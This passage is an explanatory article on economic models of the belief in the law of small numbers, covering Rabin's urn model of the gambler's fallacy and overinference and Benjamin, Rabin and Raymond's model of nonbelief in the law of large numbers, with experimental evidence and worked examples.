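# Economic Models of the Law of Small Numbers: Rabin, Benjamin and Their Co-authors

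## The law of small numbers and Rabin's urn

The law of small numbers is the exaggerated belief that a small sample will resemble the population it comes from. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the belief its ironic name in 1971. Someone who holds it expects ten tosses of a fair coin to come out very near five heads and five tails, and is too quick to suspect the coin when they don't. The belief matters to economics because investors judge analysts, fund managers and firms on short records. The economist Matthew Rabin formally modelled the belief in 2002. In 2016 Daniel Benjamin, Rabin and Collin Raymond modelled a related error, the belief that even a very large sample may differ greatly from the population.

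In both models, a source, such as a coin or a fund manager, produces a string of signals. Each signal is either a or b (heads or tails, a good year or a bad one). The rate, θ (theta), is the long-run probability that the source produces an a. The signals are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), so each has the same probability of being an a whatever came before. A fair coin that has just landed heads four times still has a 1/2 probability of landing heads on the next flip.

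Under the law of large numbers, the share of a's in a sample approaches the rate as the sample grows. The share of heads falls between 40% and 60% about two-thirds of the time in ten tosses of a fair coin, and about 96% of the time in a hundred. Someone who does not know the rate can learn about it by Bayes' rule, under which the probability of a rate given the data is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the data under that rate. A Bayesian is someone who applies this rule with a correct model of how signals arise.

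Rabin assumes that a person applies Bayes' rule to a wrong model of the world. Economists call this method quasi-Bayesian. The modeller specifies one false belief and assumes that the person reasons correctly from it. That belief must therefore account for every error in the person's conclusions, and it yields a prediction for any data the person might see.

### The IQ question

Tversky and Kahneman (1982), in a reprint of their 1971 paper, illustrate the error with an example. The mean IQ of a city's eighth graders is 100. You draw a random sample of 50 children, and the first child you test has an IQ of 150. What mean do you expect for the whole sample?

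The first score doesn't change the expected mean of the other 49 children, which is still 100. The expected total is therefore 150 + 49 × 100 = 5,050, and the expected mean is 101. Many people answer 100. When Abraham and Schultz asked 22 people in 1984, 13 said 100 and only 3 said 101. For 100 to be right, the remaining children would have to average slightly less than 100, as if their scores had to offset the high one. Tversky and Kahneman remark that only a belief in a "self-correcting" random process could justify that answer.

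The same belief, applied to the next observation, is the gambler's fallacy. After one outcome of an independent process, people think a different outcome is more likely. Someone who believes that ten coin tosses must come close to five heads will think tails is more likely after the first three land heads.

The original evidence was thin. Syed (2023), in *Should we believe in the "belief in the law of small numbers?"*, assessed a plan to repeat the 1971 problems and called the original paper "shockingly sparse" about its method, sample and findings. The result for the IQ question has held up better than this suggests, since Abraham and Schultz, among others, got the same most common answer from new subjects. The evidence for the gambler's fallacy comes mostly from later work.

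### Drawing without replacement

Rabin (2000) first set out the model in a working paper, *Inference by Believers in the Law of Small Numbers*, which the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published as Rabin (2002). The model follows Freddy, a believer in the law of small numbers. In this part of the model, Freddy knows the rate θ but is wrong about how the source produces its signals. He thinks each signal is a ball drawn without replacement from an urn of N balls, of which θN are labeled *a* and (1 − θ)N are labeled *b*, and that the urn is refilled after every two draws.

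His first prediction is correct, because θN of the N balls are a's and the chance of an a is θ. Suppose an a comes out. The urn now holds N − 1 balls, and θN − 1 of them are a's. Freddy puts the chance of a second a at

(θN − 1) / (N − 1),

which is less than θ. If a b comes out instead, all θN of the a's are still there among the N − 1 balls, and he puts the chance of an a at

θN / (N − 1),

which is more than θ. The two predictions differ by exactly 1/(N − 1), whereas a Bayesian would make the same prediction in both cases. The urn size N therefore measures the strength of the bias. For a fair coin the figures are:

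| Urn size N | Chance of heads after a head | Chance of heads after a tail |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/3 (33.3%) | 2/3 (66.7%) |
| 10 | 4/9 (44.4%) | 5/9 (55.6%) |
| 100 | 49/99 (49.5%) | 50/99 (50.5%) |
| No limit | 1/2 | 1/2 |

When the urn is very large, removing one ball hardly changes the proportions, so Freddy reasons almost exactly like a Bayesian. If the urn holds only four balls and Freddy is certain that a financial analyst succeeds in half of all years, he imagines two balls for good years and two for bad ones. After one good year, only one of the three remaining balls is good, so he puts her chance of another good year at 1/3.

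Freddy is right about the average, because his two predictions, weighted by how often he expects each first draw, average to θ. But he underestimates how often signals cluster. With N = 4, he thinks two tosses of a fair coin give two heads with probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 instead of 1/4, and one head and one tail with probability 2/3 instead of 1/2.

A very small urn can also make some pairs of draws impossible. If θ is 3/4 and N is 4, the urn holds only one b, so Freddy thinks two b's cannot come from the same urn. If he were sure of that rate, he could not explain such a pair. Rabin therefore requires that at least one of the rates Freddy considers possible gives an urn with two or more balls of each kind, so N must be at least 4. He also requires θN to be a whole number for every rate Freddy considers possible.

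Refilling the urn after every two draws keeps it from running out. It also expresses the idea that people expect balance within short stretches of a long sequence, as well as over the whole. Because each pair of draws comes from a fresh urn, Freddy treats the pairs as independent, which makes his beliefs after long sequences easy to calculate.

### What people predict

Much of the psychological evidence comes from asking people to imitate chance. Rapoport and Budescu asked subjects in one experiment to simulate 150 tosses of a fair coin, and in another to call out 150 imaginary draws, with replacement, from a deck of five red and five black cards. The subjects switched from one outcome to the other about 58% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. About 15% of their sets of three consecutive calls were all alike, compared with 25% expected in a random sequence. Rabin calculates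 from their data that the chance of repeating an outcome was 46% after it had come up once, 38% after two in a row and about 30% after three or more.

Subjects varied around these averages. Rapoport and Budescu judged that about 70% of them alternated too much, some 15% consistently repeated too much, and the rest followed no steady pattern. Asking people to produce a sequence is also an odd way to measure their beliefs, since they have to guess what the experimenter means by "random". In other experiments, Rapoport and Budescu had pairs of people play a game that rewarded unpredictability. Subjects switched 52 or 53% of the time in the game, compared with 58 or 59% when asked to produce a random sequence. The lower rate was still significantly above one half, but the difference suggests that the production task itself probably caused part of the excess switching.

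Guesses about real coins are closer to what the model describes. In a 1992 study by Kareev, college students guessed ten tosses, and 33% guessed exactly five heads and five tails, a split that chance produces 24% of the time. But this did not make their guesses any worse, because every guess is equally good when both outcomes have a probability of one half.

Gold and Hester found a way round this in an unpublished 1987 study of 120 undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh. An experimenter flipped a coin painted red on one side and black on the other. The coin landed too far away for the students to see the result, and the experimenter announced a sequence that the researchers had fixed in advance. The sequence reached flip 23 with four reds in a row. The students could then take 70 points for certain, or gamble on winning 100 points if their colour came up and nothing if it did not.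 Half would win on red and half on black. The certain 70 points were chosen by 24 of the 29 students who needed the streak to continue, but by only 8 of the 30 who needed it to end. Since both groups faced the same coin and the same prizes, the difference must reflect what they thought the coin would do.

The study had a second arm, in which the students did word puzzles for 24 minutes between flips 22 and 23 and then reviewed the earlier results. In this arm, 18 of 32 refused to bet on the streak and 13 of 29 refused to bet against it, a significantly smaller gap than in the first arm. The students had not forgotten the four reds, but they seem to have felt that earlier flips had less effect on the next one after a break. Freddy's urn does not allow for this, because it refills after a number of draws, however much time passes between them.

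Lottery players show the fallacy when betting their own money. Clotfelter and Cook (1993), in *The "Gambler's Fallacy" in Lottery Play*, followed bets on three-digit numbers in Maryland. For the 52 winning numbers they studied, median betting was 64% of its earlier level three days after a win and 93% after twelve weeks. Maryland paid every winner the same, so avoiding a recent winning number did not lower a player's expected winnings.

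In New Jersey, avoiding recent winners did cost players money. Terrell (1994), in *A Test of the Gambler's Fallacy*, studied a similar game in which the winners divided 52% of the day's takings. If 50-cent tickets were spread evenly over the thousand numbers, a winner would collect $260. The fewer people bet on a number, the more each of them collects if it wins. Numbers that had gone eight weeks or more without a win paid $260 on average, and numbers that had won within the past week paid $349. About a quarter fewer people than usual had bet on the recent winners, so a ticket on one of them was worth a third more. The $349 average comes from only 8 draws, but another 8 winning numbers, which had last won between one and two weeks earlier, paid the same on average. Terrell found a weaker bias than in Maryland, as one would expect if some players respond to how much a mistake costs them.

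Not every lottery shows this pattern. Kong, Granic and colleagues (2018), in *Judgment Error in Lottery Play*, found markets where past winning numbers attract a larger share of later bets, a form of the hot-hand bias.

The evidence with the largest stakes comes from *Decision-Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2015), which studied asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires. In all three groups, a decision in one direction made the opposite decision more likely in the next case, for reasons unrelated to the merits. The effect was stronger after longer streaks and when cases came close together in time. It was weaker among experienced decision-makers and where incentives for accuracy were stronger. Noor and Payró (2026), in *Belief in Mean Reversion and the Law of Small Numbers*, report an estimate from the loan officers' field experiment that the effect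 made up to 9% of decisions wrong in some treatments. Decisions measure the gambler's fallacy less directly than bets do, since a judge might also want to keep to a quota or seem fair. Chen and colleagues considered such explanations and found that they fitted the data less well.

Some laboratory data point the other way. In 1961 Edwards had 120 air force trainees predict a thousand signals, one at a time. He reported the gambler's fallacy in the first 200 trials and the opposite tendency in the last 600. But nobody had told the trainees how often each signal would appear, so a run of one signal could reasonably have changed their estimate of its rate. The experiment is therefore a poor test of what people believe when they know the rate.

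### How well the urn fits

The urn model matches the average rate of switching well. With N = 4 and a fair coin, Freddy expects a switch two times in three within a pair and one time in two between pairs. This averages to 58%, the rate at which Rapoport and Budescu's subjects switched.

Freddy commits the gambler's fallacy only on even-numbered draws, because he imagines a full urn before every odd-numbered draw and ignores what came earlier. If a sequence starts with a run of heads, the probability he gives to another head is 1/3 after the first, 1/2 after the second, 1/3 after the third, and so on, while real people grow more and more reluctant to repeat an outcome. No choice of N fixes this, because when the urn is refilled every two draws, his prediction never depends on more than one earlier signal. For the same reason, the model cannot explain the streak effect that Chen and colleagues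 found.

Noor and Payró make a related point. In Rabin's model, a perfectly alternating sequence is always among the most likely sequences for a fair coin, though people tend to find strict alternation too regular to be random. Freddy is also indifferent to the order within a pair, so he considers THTTHT and HTTTTH equally likely, although the second contains four tails in a row. With N = 4, he gives each a probability of 1/54, which is higher than the true 1/64. He therefore overestimates the probability of a sequence with a long streak, even though he is supposed to disbelieve in streaks.

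Rabin concedes that the split between odd and even draws is "completely artificial". He chose it because it makes the pairs independent and keeps the algebra short, and in his applications he often averages over odd and even periods. He also considered an urn with a 50% chance of renewal in each period, which would look more natural but be harder to work with. He suggests a longer refill cycle as well, which would let the bias build up along a streak. For example, if an urn starts with five heads among ten balls and is refilled after four draws, four of the nine remaining balls are heads after one head is drawn, three of eight after two, and two of seven after three.

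| Identical outcomes in a row | Chance of another: Rapoport and Budescu's subjects | Urn of 4, refilled after two draws | Urn of 10, refilled after four draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 33% | 44% |
| 2 | 38% | 50% | 38% |
| 3 | 30% (three or more) | 33% | 29% |

The last column is very close to the subjects' figures, but it overstates the model's fit because it assumes that the run begins with a fresh urn. If a tail comes out first and then a head, four of each remain and Freddy puts the chance of another head at 50%. The bias also still vanishes when the urn is refilled, though this now happens after four draws. Overall, this version of Freddy expects a switch 54% of the time, which is too low. A longer cycle shows that drawing without replacement can produce a growing bias, but it does not give a single urn that matches everything people do.

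It is also unclear whether anyone thinks this way. In *Beliefs underlying random sampling*, Pollatsek, Konold and colleagues gave 205 students a version of the IQ question that used SAT scores. The mean in a school district is 400, and the first of ten students sampled scores 250. The students estimated the mean for all ten, then for the other nine. Someone who pictures an urn should expect the nine to make up the deficit and average more than 400. Only 12% answered this way. A third said 400 both times, and 21% gave the correct answers, 385 and 400. Among those who said 400 for the ten, 71% also said 400 for the nine.

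Those two answers contradict each other. A quasi-Bayesian could not give both, because he has a single consistent picture of the process, even if it is wrong. The students seem to have assumed that any random sample looks like its population, without considering what this implied for the rest of the data. The urn is better understood as a summary of people's predictions than as a description of their reasoning. It has some support as a summary. In *Predicting Outcomes in a Sequence of Binary Events*, Rao and Hastie (2023) reviewed rival accounts of such judgments and preferred an interpretation based on Rabin's version of the law.

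Some doubt that the fallacy is an error of reasoning. The philosopher Kevin Dorst argues in *Bayesians Commit the Gambler's Fallacy* (2024) that people who are unsure how a process works but learn about it correctly will, on average, expect too much switching, because independent data rule out "streaky" hypotheses faster than "switchy" ones. Rabin allows for a similar possibility, noting that his mathematics would be the same if people understood independence perfectly but underestimated how common it is. Such uncertainty is more plausible for a loan officer than for someone betting on a lottery draw.

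For economics, how people respond to the data matters more than why. The model restricts these responses tightly, because a single number, N, sets the strength of both the gambler's fallacy and overinference, Freddy's habit of reading too much into a short record when he does not know the rate. Rabin suspected that so simple a model would "not calibrate well", and that a realistic one would need more parameters to let the two effects vary separately.

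## What a believer infers about one source and about many

An investor who hires a financial analyst has to work out how good she is from her results. Rabin assumes that Freddy starts with correct beliefs about how common each rate is, and that his only mistake is to imagine an urn for each rate.

### Two good years

In Rabin's main example, a bad analyst succeeds in 1/4 of years, an average one in 1/2 and a good one in 3/4. The three types are equally common. An observer sees an analyst succeed two years in a row and estimates how likely she is to be good.

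A good analyst really has two good years in a row with probability 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16. Freddy with N = 4 pictures her as an urn of three good years and one bad one, so he puts the chance at 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2. The same calculation for the other types gives:

| Type of analyst | True chance of two good years | Freddy's chance (N = 4) | Bayesian's belief afterwards | Freddy's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
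| Bad | 1/16 | 0 | 1/14 (7%) | 0 |
| Average | 4/16 | 1/6 | 4/14 (29%) | 1/4 (25%) |
| Good | 9/16 | 1/2 | 9/14 (64%) | 3/4 (75%) |

Freddy underestimates the chance of two good years for every type, but by a larger proportion for worse analysts, because removing one *a* matters more when the urn holds fewer. The bad analyst's urn holds only one, so Freddy thinks a second good year is impossible. The average analyst's chance of a second good year falls by a third, from 1/2 to 1/3, and the good analyst's by only a ninth, from 3/4 to 2/3. Freddy therefore treats two good years as stronger evidence of talent than they are. With N = 8 he overinfers less, and puts the probability that the analyst is good at 68%.

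After one good year, Freddy and the Bayesian agree that she is good with probability 1/2, because the first ball comes from a full urn. But the Bayesian expects another good year with probability 58% and Freddy with only 44%, since he thinks she has used up one of her good years. If she succeeds anyway, Freddy imagines a fresh urn and overestimates her chance of a third good year, putting it at 69% compared with the Bayesian's 64%.

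Freddy draws the correct inference from a pair with one good year and one bad year. He overestimates the probability of such a pair by a factor of N/(N − 1), but the factor is the same for every type of analyst, so it cancels out when he compares types. All his errors about the rate come from pairs of two good or two bad years, so the order of the results affects his conclusion when it shouldn't. If an analyst alternates good, bad, good, bad, both Freddy and the Bayesian think she is average with probability 47%. If she has two good years followed by two bad ones, the Bayesian's probability is still 47%, but Freddy with N = 4 is certain she is average.

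### A long record

Over a long record, the same reasoning can make Freddy underestimate a good analyst. Suppose she has six good years and then two bad ones. She has succeeded 3/4 of the time, and a Bayesian thinks she is good with probability 73%. Freddy with N = 4 is sure that she is average. A good analyst's urn holds only one bad year, so he thinks she can't be good after two bad years from the same urn. He also rules out that she is bad, because a bad analyst's urn holds only one good year and she has had two from the same urn.

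Every good analyst eventually has such a pair of bad years, so Freddy ends up certain that the analyst is average, even though she keeps succeeding three years out of four. Rabin proves that, when N is even, Freddy's long-run belief is never more extreme than the true rate and is sometimes closer to one half.

Rabin guesses that this long-run error is not very important in practice. A good analyst has two bad years in a given pair with probability 1/16, so the first such pair takes 32 years on average. With N = 8, Freddy eventually learns the truth in this example, because the good analyst's urn contains two bad years. When the urn is refilled every two draws, Rabin found the error only where the urn held a single ball of one kind. A longer cycle can produce the error even when no sequence is impossible. With N = 100 and three draws per urn, for example, Freddy eventually rejects a true rate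 of 0.97 in favour of 0.96. If he sees only the totals, not the order, he learns the true rate.

An obvious objection is that Freddy sees far more streaks than he expects, so he should notice that something is wrong with his picture of the world. His error lasts in the long run only because he starts out giving exactly zero probability to signals being independent. If he gave that possibility even a little weight, a long enough record would convince him of it.

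Rabin has three replies. First, the model is meant to describe someone of limited reasoning ability, and discovering the mistake is often as hard as avoiding it. Second, real situations are much messier than the model, which makes a wrong theory harder to detect. Third, people do keep making the mistake. Most of the experimental subjects were well-educated adults who had seen plenty of chance events before the experiments, and in a market experiment that Colin Camerer ran in 1987, subjects kept overinferring through fifty rounds.

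The last reply is the strongest, but it shows only that experience does not remove the bias. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue found a weaker gambler's fallacy among experienced decision-makers, which suggests that people partly correct it. The replies therefore support the results about short records better than those about infinite records.

Noor and Payró reach a different long-run result because their believer expects the share of *a*'s in the whole record to move towards the true rate, whereas Freddy expects balance within each pair. They prove that, if their believer considers a finite number of rates and gives each some initial weight, he will almost surely never rule out the true one. By the law of large numbers, the share of *a*'s settles near the true rate. From then on, each new signal leaves the record closer to the true rate than to any other he considers, so it counts in favour of the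 true rate.

He may still fail to become certain. If his belief in self-correction fades quickly as the record grows, he learns little from later signals and can keep giving weight to wrong rates. If it stays equally strong, he learns the truth. But in the cases that Noor and Payró work out, the probabilities he gives to an *a* and a *b* after the same history do not always add up to one, whereas Freddy's, though wrong, do.

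Freddy expects the correct long-run share of *a*'s but misjudges how often the bad years fall together. With N = 4, he expects a good analyst to have two good years in half of all pairs of years and one in the other half, which comes to 3/4, the correct share. Noor and Payró are therefore mistaken when they say that he goes wrong because he expects the wrong long-run share.

The choice between the two models depends on whether people look at the whole record or only at the latest part. Noor and Payró suggest an experiment that could settle this. The experimenter tells someone that a coin has been tossed 25 times and that the last five were heads, then offers to sell them the first twenty results. Someone who expects the whole record to balance would pay for those results, but someone who cares only about recent tosses would not.

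### Differences that do not exist

So far Freddy has known how common each type of analyst is. In practice he would have to learn this too, perhaps from a magazine that lists the last two years' results for hundreds of fund managers. Rabin considers this case one of the most important for economics.

Suppose every manager is in fact average. A quarter of them will have two good years, a quarter two bad years, and half one of each. Freddy expects more mixed records than this from average managers, 57% when N = 8. Since only half the records are mixed, he infers fictitious variation, concluding that some of the managers must be good and others bad.

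Its size follows from the mixed pairs. Let q be the true share of managers who are good, and let the same share be bad. The true proportion of mixed records is 1/2 − q/4. If Freddy believes that the share is r instead of q, he expects a proportion of (1/2 − r/4) × N/(N − 1). He settles on the r that makes the two equal:

r = 2/N + q(N − 1)/N.

The share cannot exceed 1/2, since good and bad managers together cannot make up more than the whole population. With N = 4, Freddy therefore believes that half of managers are good and half are bad, whatever the truth. If all managers are really average, he believes:

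| Urn size N | Good | Bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 8 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 20 | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| 100 | 2% | 2% | 96% |

The objection that Freddy should notice his mistake is much weaker here. With N = 8, his imagined population of managers would produce two good years a quarter of the time, two bad years a quarter of the time and a mixed record half the time, which is exactly what he sees. He could not discover his mistake from any number of two-year records, even if he initially gave some weight to independence.

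With longer records, Freddy would exaggerate the differences between analysts less. Rabin shows this with a simpler population, in which all analysts succeed half of the time but Freddy thinks each may succeed never, half of the time or always. With N = 4 and two years per analyst, he comes to believe that 12.5% always succeed and 12.5% never do. With four years per analyst, each share falls to 3.7%. But in the earlier example, where good analysts succeed 3/4 of the time, very long records with N = 4 would eventually convince him that everyone was average, even if some analysts were good and others bad.

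Fictitious variation also makes overinference worse. Freddy now begins with a false belief about how much talent varies, so he reads too much into even one good year. Suppose Freddy has N = 8 and has concluded from the magazine that a quarter of managers are good. When he sees a manager have two good years, he puts the probability that she is good at 54%. He expects her to succeed in 62.5% of future years, when the true figure is 50%, and may pay a fee for the extra success he expects. Rabin singles out this belief in nonexistent differences between mutual-fund managers in the abstract of his published article.

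Investors seem to act on short track records. *Do sophisticated investors believe in the law of small numbers?* (2009) examined 752 hedge funds between 1994 and 2000 and found that investors hired managers after winning streaks and fired them after losing streaks. The study attributes this to belief in the law of small numbers. But the same behaviour would be sensible if some managers really were much better than others, so showing that investors are making a mistake also requires knowing how much managers differ in skill.

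Noor and Payró (2026) point out in *A Subjective Theory of Belief in the Gambler's Fallacy* that most economic settings have no known independent process against which to judge a belief wrong. For example, a trader who expects an asset's returns to revert may know something that the economist does not. Noor and Payró therefore define a belief in mean reversion from the person's predictions alone, without assuming that it is mistaken.

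The sources that Freddy compares can be separate performances by the same person. Bushong (2025), in *Information and Learning*, a set of course slides on Rabin's model, applies the argument to a basketball player who takes two shots per game and always has a 50% chance of scoring. Freddy with N = 8 treats each game as a new urn and concludes that the player is hot in a quarter of games and cold in another quarter. The gambler's fallacy has led him to a hot-hand bias, because he expects too few streaks and explains the ones he sees by imagining that the player's ability changes. Rabin suggested this link, and Rabin and Vayanos (2010) later modelled it in full in *The Gambler's and Hot-Hand Fallacies*.

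Rabin found an example in the sports pages. Bimbo Coles, a guard who had made 37.9% of his shots the previous season, made 15 of 26 over four games, and a newspaper called the turnaround "stunning". In the next four games he made 7 of 21. Rabin calculates that a player whose ability had not changed would have about a 2% chance of making 15 of a given 26 shots, but a 76% chance of doing so at some point in the season. However, Coles made 45% of his shots over the rest of the season, so he probably had improved.

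### Hiring and firing

Unlike a magazine reader, who sees everyone's results, an employer may see only the results of people he has hired, and only while he keeps them. Rabin shows that this limited view can make Freddy too pessimistic.

Suppose again that all analysts succeed half the time, but Freddy thinks some may always succeed and others never. He hires one analyst after another. He may replace each after two years and must do so after four. If he fires those who start with two bad years, out of every sixteen analysts, on average four leave early, one has four good years, and eleven have a mixed record that can only come from an average analyst.

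With N = 4, Freddy thinks an average analyst has a one in six chance of starting with two bad years, but the true chance is one in four. He attributes the extra failures to bad analysts, and comes to believe that 25/232 of analysts (10.8%) are bad and 9/232 (3.9%) are good. If he had kept everyone for four years, he would have believed that 5/136 (3.7%) were bad and the same share were good.

The difference arises because he corrects only one of his two mistakes. When an analyst starts well, he thinks too highly of her, but he keeps her and often finds out that she is average. When an analyst starts badly, he thinks too little of her and fires her, so he never finds out whether she is average. He ends up believing that analysts succeed 46.6% of the time on average, instead of 50%.

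His beliefs can then lead him to keep doing what he already does. At some switching costs, an employer who has never fired anyone early sees little variation in talent and decides that firing isn't worth the cost. Another employer with the same costs, who has been firing analysts after two bad years, thinks bad analysts are more common and so keeps firing. A Bayesian would learn the truth under either policy. Since all the analysts are equally good, the employer who keeps firing is paying to look for better ones who don't exist. Rabin notes that raising the cost of switching could even make him better off.

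The result depends on when Freddy is allowed to fire people. If he could do so after one year, the gambler's fallacy might lead him to dismiss an analyst after a good year, because he thought a bad one was due, and keep another after a bad year. Rabin allows firing only at the end of each two-year urn, partly to avoid this, arguing that beliefs about talent would matter more in decisions about longer employment.

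A later model, in Kevin He's *Mislearning from censored data* (2022), produces a similar pessimism when people learn from predecessors who stopped searching after good results. In the paper's recruitment example, a manager who finds a strong candidate early stops looking, so the experience passed on to junior managers includes runs of weak candidates but no runs of strong ones. Managers who believe in the gambler's fallacy expect a better candidate to follow a weak one. When this happens less often than they expect, they blame the labour pool, become too pessimistic about it and, in later searches, settle for a candidate too soon.

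### Stock prices

Rabin also applies the model to a puzzle in finance. Stock prices seem to underreact to news at first but overreact over several years. Shares keep rising after unexpectedly good earnings, yet Werner De Bondt and Richard Thaler found in 1985 that portfolios of stocks with very poor past returns later did better than portfolios of past winners.

In Rabin's example, each month brings good or bad news about a firm. The news is always good for 1/7 of firms, always bad for another 1/7, and good half the time for the remaining 5/7. Investors watch one stock for four months and then move to another. From this experience, Freddy with N = 4 comes to believe that 23/136 of firms (16.9%) are at each extreme, when the true share is 1/7 (14.3%).

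At any time, a quarter of a firm's investors have just arrived and have seen no news about it. The others have seen one, two or three months of news. The table first gives the probability of good news next month for an investor who has seen only the good months shown. It then gives the average probability over all four groups when bad news came before the run of good months.

| Good months in a row | One investor: Freddy | One investor: Bayesian | All investors: Freddies | All investors: Bayesians |
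|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 64.3% | 47.3% | 53.6% |
| 2 | 80.3% | 72.2% | 54.9% | 59.1% |
| 3 | 83.6% | 80.8% | 67.4% | 66.8% |

After one good month, the gambler's fallacy dominates and Freddy expects too little good news. After a second, he is too confident that the firm is excellent and expects too much. Investors as a group switch from underreaction to overreaction later, because some of them have not seen the whole run. On average, they react too little to one or two good months and slightly too much to three.

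The overreaction in the group is only 0.6 percentage points. The pattern depends on the numbers chosen, and Rabin does not claim that it is general. The example also uses firms whose news is always good. If the best firms had occasional bad months, a long record could make Freddy underestimate them, which would work against the pattern.

Other models explain the same puzzle, and Rabin says he does not know whether his is psychologically more accurate. Nicholas Barberis, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, for example, assume that earnings follow a random walk but that investors think they tend either to reverse or to continue. In *The Law of Small Numbers in Financial Markets*, Jin and Peng later built a model in which investors expect short price trends to reverse and long ones to persist, which again produces short-term momentum and long-term reversals.

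Rabin suggests a way to distinguish his explanation from those in which investors are slow to change their minds. Freddy underreacts to a good month because he thinks a bad one is due, not because he has learned too little about the firm. If investors inferred too little about a firm's long-term prospects from short-term results, the law of small numbers could not be the main explanation.

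## Why large samples fail to convince: the 2016 model

Besides reading too much into a short record, as Freddy does, people tend to read too little into a long one. Kahneman and Tversky (1972), in *Subjective Probability*, found that people's beliefs about samples hardly depend on sample size. The median subject thought a fair coin had about a 1/5 chance of landing heads between 45% and 55% of the time, and about a 1/20 chance of landing heads between 75% and 85% of the time, whether it was tossed 10, 100 or 1,000 times. These answers are roughly right for ten tosses, where the true chances are about 1/4 and 1/25. In a thousand tosses, the share of heads almost always falls between 45% and 55%, but the subjects' answers imply a 79% chance that it falls outside that range.

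Kahneman and Tversky attributed this to representativeness, the tendency to judge how likely a sample is by how closely it resembles the population. Sample size is not a property of the population, so it has little effect on the judgment.

People's answers depend on how the question divides up the outcomes. Someone spreading 100% over eleven ranges tends to give something to each, which inflates the estimates for the unlikely ones. In *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples*, Benjamin, Moore and Rabin (2017) varied the ranges and offered small payments for accuracy. The chance of getting 451 to 549 heads in a thousand tosses is 99.8%, but subjects in their first experiment put it at 19% when they had eleven ranges and at 40% when they had three.

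The error is real, but smaller and less uniform across subjects than the 1972 answers suggest. When subjects judged five ranges with similar true probabilities, the error nearly vanished for ten tosses, but for a thousand tosses it only shrank. In the thousand-toss case, the two extreme ranges each had a true probability of 21.5%, and subjects gave them 26% and 27%. About half of the subjects overestimated the probability of both extremes, while about half overestimated that of the middle range.

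### A new rate for every sample

*A Model of Nonbelief in the Law of Large Numbers* (2016; earlier version 2014), by Benjamin, Rabin and Raymond, builds a formal model on the 1972 finding. Their nonbeliever, Barney, knows the true rate, θ, but acts as if each sample had its own subjective rate, β, which varies around θ from one sample to the next. Given β, he thinks the signals are independent. If β is 0.6 for a sample of a thousand births, he expects about 600 boys, even though he knows that half of all babies are boys.

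Benjamin and colleagues quantify this by assuming that β follows a beta distribution, a standard family of curves on the range from 0 to 1, with parameters θψ and (1 − θ)ψ. The average of β is θ, and ψ (psi) determines how tightly β clusters around θ, so a smaller ψ means a stronger bias. They estimate from earlier experiments that ψ lies between 7 and 15.

The variance that Barney expects in the share of *a*'s among n signals is

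θ(1 − θ)(ψ + n) / [n(ψ + 1)].

For a fair coin and ψ = 10, this gives the following standard deviations, in percentage points:

| Tosses | True standard deviation | Barney's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 15.8 | 21.3 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 15.8 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 15.2 |
| No limit | 0 | 15.1 |

Barney gives the right odds for a single toss, since β averages 1/2. But after the first hundred tosses, adding more hardly narrows the range he expects for the share of heads. He thinks the share in even a very large sample is as uncertain as it really is in eleven tosses.

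With ψ = 10, Barney thinks a very large sample has a 24% chance of containing between 45% and 55% heads and a 4% chance of containing between 75% and 85%. These figures are close to the answers from 1972. The model fits less well for ten tosses, where Barney puts the chance of exactly five heads at 17%. The true chance is 25%, and the subjects in 2017 were roughly right, so the model predicts the error at smaller sample sizes than people show it.

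If Barney sees 600 heads in a thousand tosses of a coin he knows to be fair, he still expects half of the next thousand to be heads, because he believes the next sample will have a new β. Someone who doubted that the coin was fair would expect more than half.

### What unlimited data can teach him

When Barney does not know the rate, he applies Bayes' rule to these beliefs. Suppose the rate is either 0.6 or 0.4, each equally likely at first, and ψ is 10. After x *a*'s and y *b*'s, his odds in favour of 0.6 are

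(x + 5)(x + 4) / [(y + 5)(y + 4)].

A Bayesian's odds are 1.5 raised to the power of the number of *a*'s minus the number of *b*'s. The table shows how sure each would be that the rate is 0.6.

| Signals | Bayesian | Barney |
|---|---|---|
| 1 *a* | 60% | 60% |
| 6 *a*'s, 4 *b*'s | 69% | 60% |
| 60 *a*'s, 40 *b*'s | 99.97% | 68% |
| 600 *a*'s, 400 *b*'s | Almost 100% | 69% |

Even an unlimited sample leaves Barney only 69% sure of the true rate. If he is deciding between rates of 0.6 and 0.4 and the true rate is 0.6, the share of *a*'s settles at 0.6. Barney takes this to be the sample's β and compares how likely that β is under each rate. The height of the beta curve is proportional to β⁵(1 − β)³ if the rate is 0.6 and to β³(1 − β)⁵ if it is 0.4. The ratio of the first to the second is [β/(1 − β)]², which is 1.5², or 2.25, when β is 0.6. Odds of 2.25 to 1 are a probability of 69%.

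A Bayesian would reach the same odds after only six *a*'s and four *b*'s. Whenever the two possible rates add up to one, an unlimited record has the same effect on Barney as ψ typical signals have on a Bayesian. With ψ = 7 he ends up 64% sure of the true rate, and with ψ = 15, 77% sure.

Ten signals are enough when the rates are far apart. If they are 0.8 and 0.2, the limit is 4⁶, or 4,096 to 1, and Barney becomes 99.98% sure. The bias therefore matters most when each signal is weak, which is also when large samples are most useful.

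The data can move Barney's odds only so far, so his initial belief always matters. If the rates are 0.6 and 0.4 and he starts out more than 2.25 to 1 in favour of the wrong one, no amount of data will make him think the right one more likely. If he starts at 3 to 1, his odds will fall only to 4 to 3. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that this is how people stay too optimistic about their own self-control. Someone who buys potato chips, sure that he will eat only a few, may never stop buying them despite years of evidence that he eats more, if his initial belief was strong enough.

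Barney does not underinfer from every sample. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.6, and 53 of 80 signals are *a*'s. The Bayesian gives 0.7 a probability of 60%, while Barney very slightly favours 0.6. But when the two rates add up to one, Barney underinfers from every sample of two or more signals that favours either rate.

### Friends, magazines and vivid stories

Barney expects to learn little from a large sample, so he will not pay much for one. Benjamin and colleagues imagine him choosing between a Volvo and a Lada. He can ask one friend or buy *Consumer Reports*, a magazine that summarises the experiences of thousands of owners.

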